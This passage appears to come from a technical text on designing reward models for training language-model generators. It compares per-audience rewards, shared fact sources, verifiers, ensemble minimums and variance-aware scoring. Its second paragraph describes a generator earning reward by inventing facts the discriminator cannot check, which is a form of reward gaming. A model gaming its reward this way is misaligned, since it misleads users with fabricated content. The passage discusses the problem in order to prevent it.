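When people disagree because they want different things, the developer can give the reward model information about the audience, or train a separate reward for each group, as PARED did for adults and children. Both approaches require enough labels from each group and a way to identify the audience when the generator is in use. They are wrong for disagreements about facts, because a reward fitted to people who believe a falsehood will favour answers that repeat it.

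If the problem is missing facts, both models need them. If only the generator has the facts, it can still earn reward by inventing better ones, and if only the discriminator has them, it will penalise inventions that the generator cannot replace. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both models, but their dataset contains only titles and abstracts, so someone would have to collect the results first. The developer could also pair real abstracts with results from other projects and label these pairs as bad examples, so that the discriminator learns to check the facts as well as the style.

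A verifier can handle whatever a program can check. For grant abstracts, it could confirm that every reported number appears in the supplied results and that every cited paper exists. Multiplying the result of this check by the discriminator's score, as VARL does, would prevent good style from compensating for an invented number. The verifier wouldn't show whether the hypothesis is interesting or the planned experiments are sensible.

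When the data doesn't determine which reward is right, the developer can use the lowest score from an ensemble. In the medical example, this score is 1 for correct answers with a source and 0 for everything else. A generator trained on it is accurate 63% of the time, compared with 83% for the right reward and 36% for the wrong one.

Reward models built from the same language model may all fit the data with the same wrong reward function, so Christian and colleagues' results are a reason to use different base models in the ensemble.

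A reward model can also predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Adding labels for whether individual answers exceed two quality thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", determines the scale. The spread can then show that people disagree about an answer, but the developer still has to decide whose judgement the generator should follow.
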